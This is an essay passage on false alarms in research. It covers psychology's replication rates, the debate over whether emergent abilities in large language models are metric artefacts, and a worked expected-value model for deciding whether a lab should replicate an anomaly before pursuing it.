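Psychologists have better data on false alarms than machine-learning researchers do. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading journals, registering its plans in advance and reporting every result. Of the 97 original studies with positive findings, 35 (36%) produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction when repeated. About 89 should have done so if all the original effects had been real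 and accurately measured. On average, the replication effects were half the size of the originals.

The collaboration also had people rate how surprising each original effect was. More surprising effects were less likely to replicate, as Bayes' rule would suggest, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.244), and surprise was one of about a dozen characteristics the team examined. An effect can also be surprising without contradicting a current theory. The finding may not extend beyond three psychology journals, let alone to neural networks, where repeating an experiment is often easier.

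The strength of the original evidence was a somewhat better guide to whether a study would replicate. Among studies with an original P value below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 18% of those that barely reached significance. The importance of an effect had little relation to whether it replicated. If this held in machine learning, choosing anomalies by importance would not carry the extra risk of false alarms that comes with choosing surprising ones.

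### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

An effect can replicate and still be a false alarm. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. Such sudden gains conflict with the natural assumption that a model's skills will improve as steadily as its loss, though they don't contradict scaling laws, which describe average loss.

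In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must write a five-digit sum and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its loss per digit is L, it gets each digit right with probability p = e⁻ᴸ and, if errors in different digits are independent, the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p). The table gives invented figures for a family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

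| Relative size | Loss per digit | Fully correct answers | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 61% | 0.5 |

Someone who counted only fully correct answers would conclude that the two smallest models could hardly add and that the ability appeared around the third, even though the number of wrong digits would fall steadily from the start. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because the smallest model would usually get none of 1,000 questions right.

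Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which had apparently acquired arithmetic suddenly. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from the share of fully correct answers to the number of symbol changes needed to correct an answer. The jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the original measure. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which give each answer either full credit or none. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps in multiple-choice scores, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

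Repeating the original experiments would have reproduced the jumps in accuracy every time. The error was inferring a sudden change in the models from a sudden change in accuracy. Researchers could find this error only by measuring something else.

But a smooth metric can mislead too. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that a good metric for multiple-choice questions has to reflect whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues found that, even with continuous metrics, performance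 on two large exams stayed at chance until a model's training loss fell below a threshold, after which performance began to rise.

Later work mostly supports both sides in part. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that the abilities evaporate, citing jumps that remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scoring, but reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes another proposed explanation, that the abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt).

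*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds a complication for anyone planning a replication. Models of the same size, trained the same way from different random seeds, can split into a group that acquires a skill and a group that does not. If 20% of runs succeed at one size and 40% at the next, the odds of success have changed only moderately. But a team that trains a single model of each size has about a one in three chance of seeing failure followed by success, which looks like a breakthrough. The two groups can remain distinct under continuous metrics, so this is not the artefact that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

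*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. They do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Anyone who pursued emergent abilities in 2022 was therefore studying a mixture of real anomalies and artefacts, and could have removed many of the artefacts with little effort by rescoring old answers on a different metric.

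### Two anomalies and one budget

To compare the two invented anomalies, suppose the laboratory needs 5 units of effort to pursue either one. An explanation that leads to a revision of theory is worth 60 units. A local finding, which matters only for the model in question, is worth 5, and a false alarm is worth nothing.

The scaling anomaly has a probability of 0.2 of being real, as calculated above. If it is real, the laboratory estimates a 0.5 chance that explaining it will lead to a revision, because a trusted law must be wrong somewhere. The fine-tuning anomaly has a 0.7 chance of being real but only a 0.1 chance of then leading to a revision. Let p be the probability that an anomaly is real and q the probability that a real one leads to a revision. If the laboratory starts work at once, the expected value is

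p × [60q + 5(1 − q)] − 5.

That comes to 0.2 × 32.5 − 5 = 1.5 for the scaling anomaly and 0.7 × 10.5 − 5 = 2.35 for the fine-tuning anomaly, so the laboratory should ignore the contradiction.

Now suppose it can first run a decisive replication, which costs 1 and reveals for certain whether the effect is real. It then pays the remaining 5 only for a real effect, and the expected value becomes

p × [60q + 5(1 − q) − 5] − 1.

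| | Pursue at once | Replicate first |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling anomaly (contradicts a theory) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuning anomaly (no theory) | 2.35 | 2.85 |

The order reverses for replication, which is worth more for the scaling anomaly because the laboratory is more likely to waste its effort there. Replicating the scaling anomaly has an 80% chance of saving 5 units, compared with 30% for the fine-tuning anomaly.

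The laboratory does better still if it can move on after a failed replication. Checking the scaling anomaly first, then turning to the fine-tuning anomaly if the check fails, is worth 4.5 + 0.8 × 2.85, or 6.78, compared with 4.2 for the reverse order. The laboratory is then using contradiction to decide which anomaly to check first, and a false alarm uses 1 unit instead of 5.

All these inputs are guesses, but some are better than others. A laboratory can estimate its costs from experience. It can base the probability that an effect is real on how often similar results have held up, if there is a record of them. If the laboratory replicates first, the contradiction remains the better choice to pursue until its probability of being real falls to 0.14. If the evidence favors a real effect by 5 to 1, that corresponds to an initial probability of about 0.03. An apparent violation of a very well-tested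 theory could easily start lower than that.

When replication comes first, the two anomalies rank in the same order for any revision value above 5, provided that a revision is worth the same in both cases. The figure of 60, which looks like the roughest guess, therefore doesn't affect the ranking. A local finding is worth exactly the resources needed to pursue it, so the comparison depends only on the chance that an anomaly is real and leads to a revision. That chance is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, for the scaling anomaly and 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%, for the fine-tuning anomaly.

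The ranking is much more sensitive to the chances of a revision, and nobody has good data on those. The fine-tuning anomaly would rank higher if the contradiction's chance were below 0.35 instead of 0.5, or if its own chance were 0.15 instead of 0.1. Few researchers could tell 0.1 from 0.15, and the cases that might guide them are mostly famous successes. A register of anomalies would have to supply these two probabilities.

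If replication costs more than 3.15, the laboratory does best to skip it and pursue the fine-tuning anomaly at once, for an expected value of 2.35. Replication can also confirm false alarms, as repeating the arithmetic tests would have done with the jumps in accuracy. If replication costs 1 and always confirms a real effect, the scaling anomaly stays ahead as long as replication confirms fewer than about 54% of false alarms.

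Some anomalies in machine learning are much harder to replicate than others. Anyone who doubted the edge of stability could check it in a small network. Schaeffer and colleagues could query the GPT-3 models directly, but other companies hadn't released their models and, in most cases, hadn't released the models' outputs either. If a departure from a scaling law appears only in the largest model a company has trained, a decisive replication may require training that model again.
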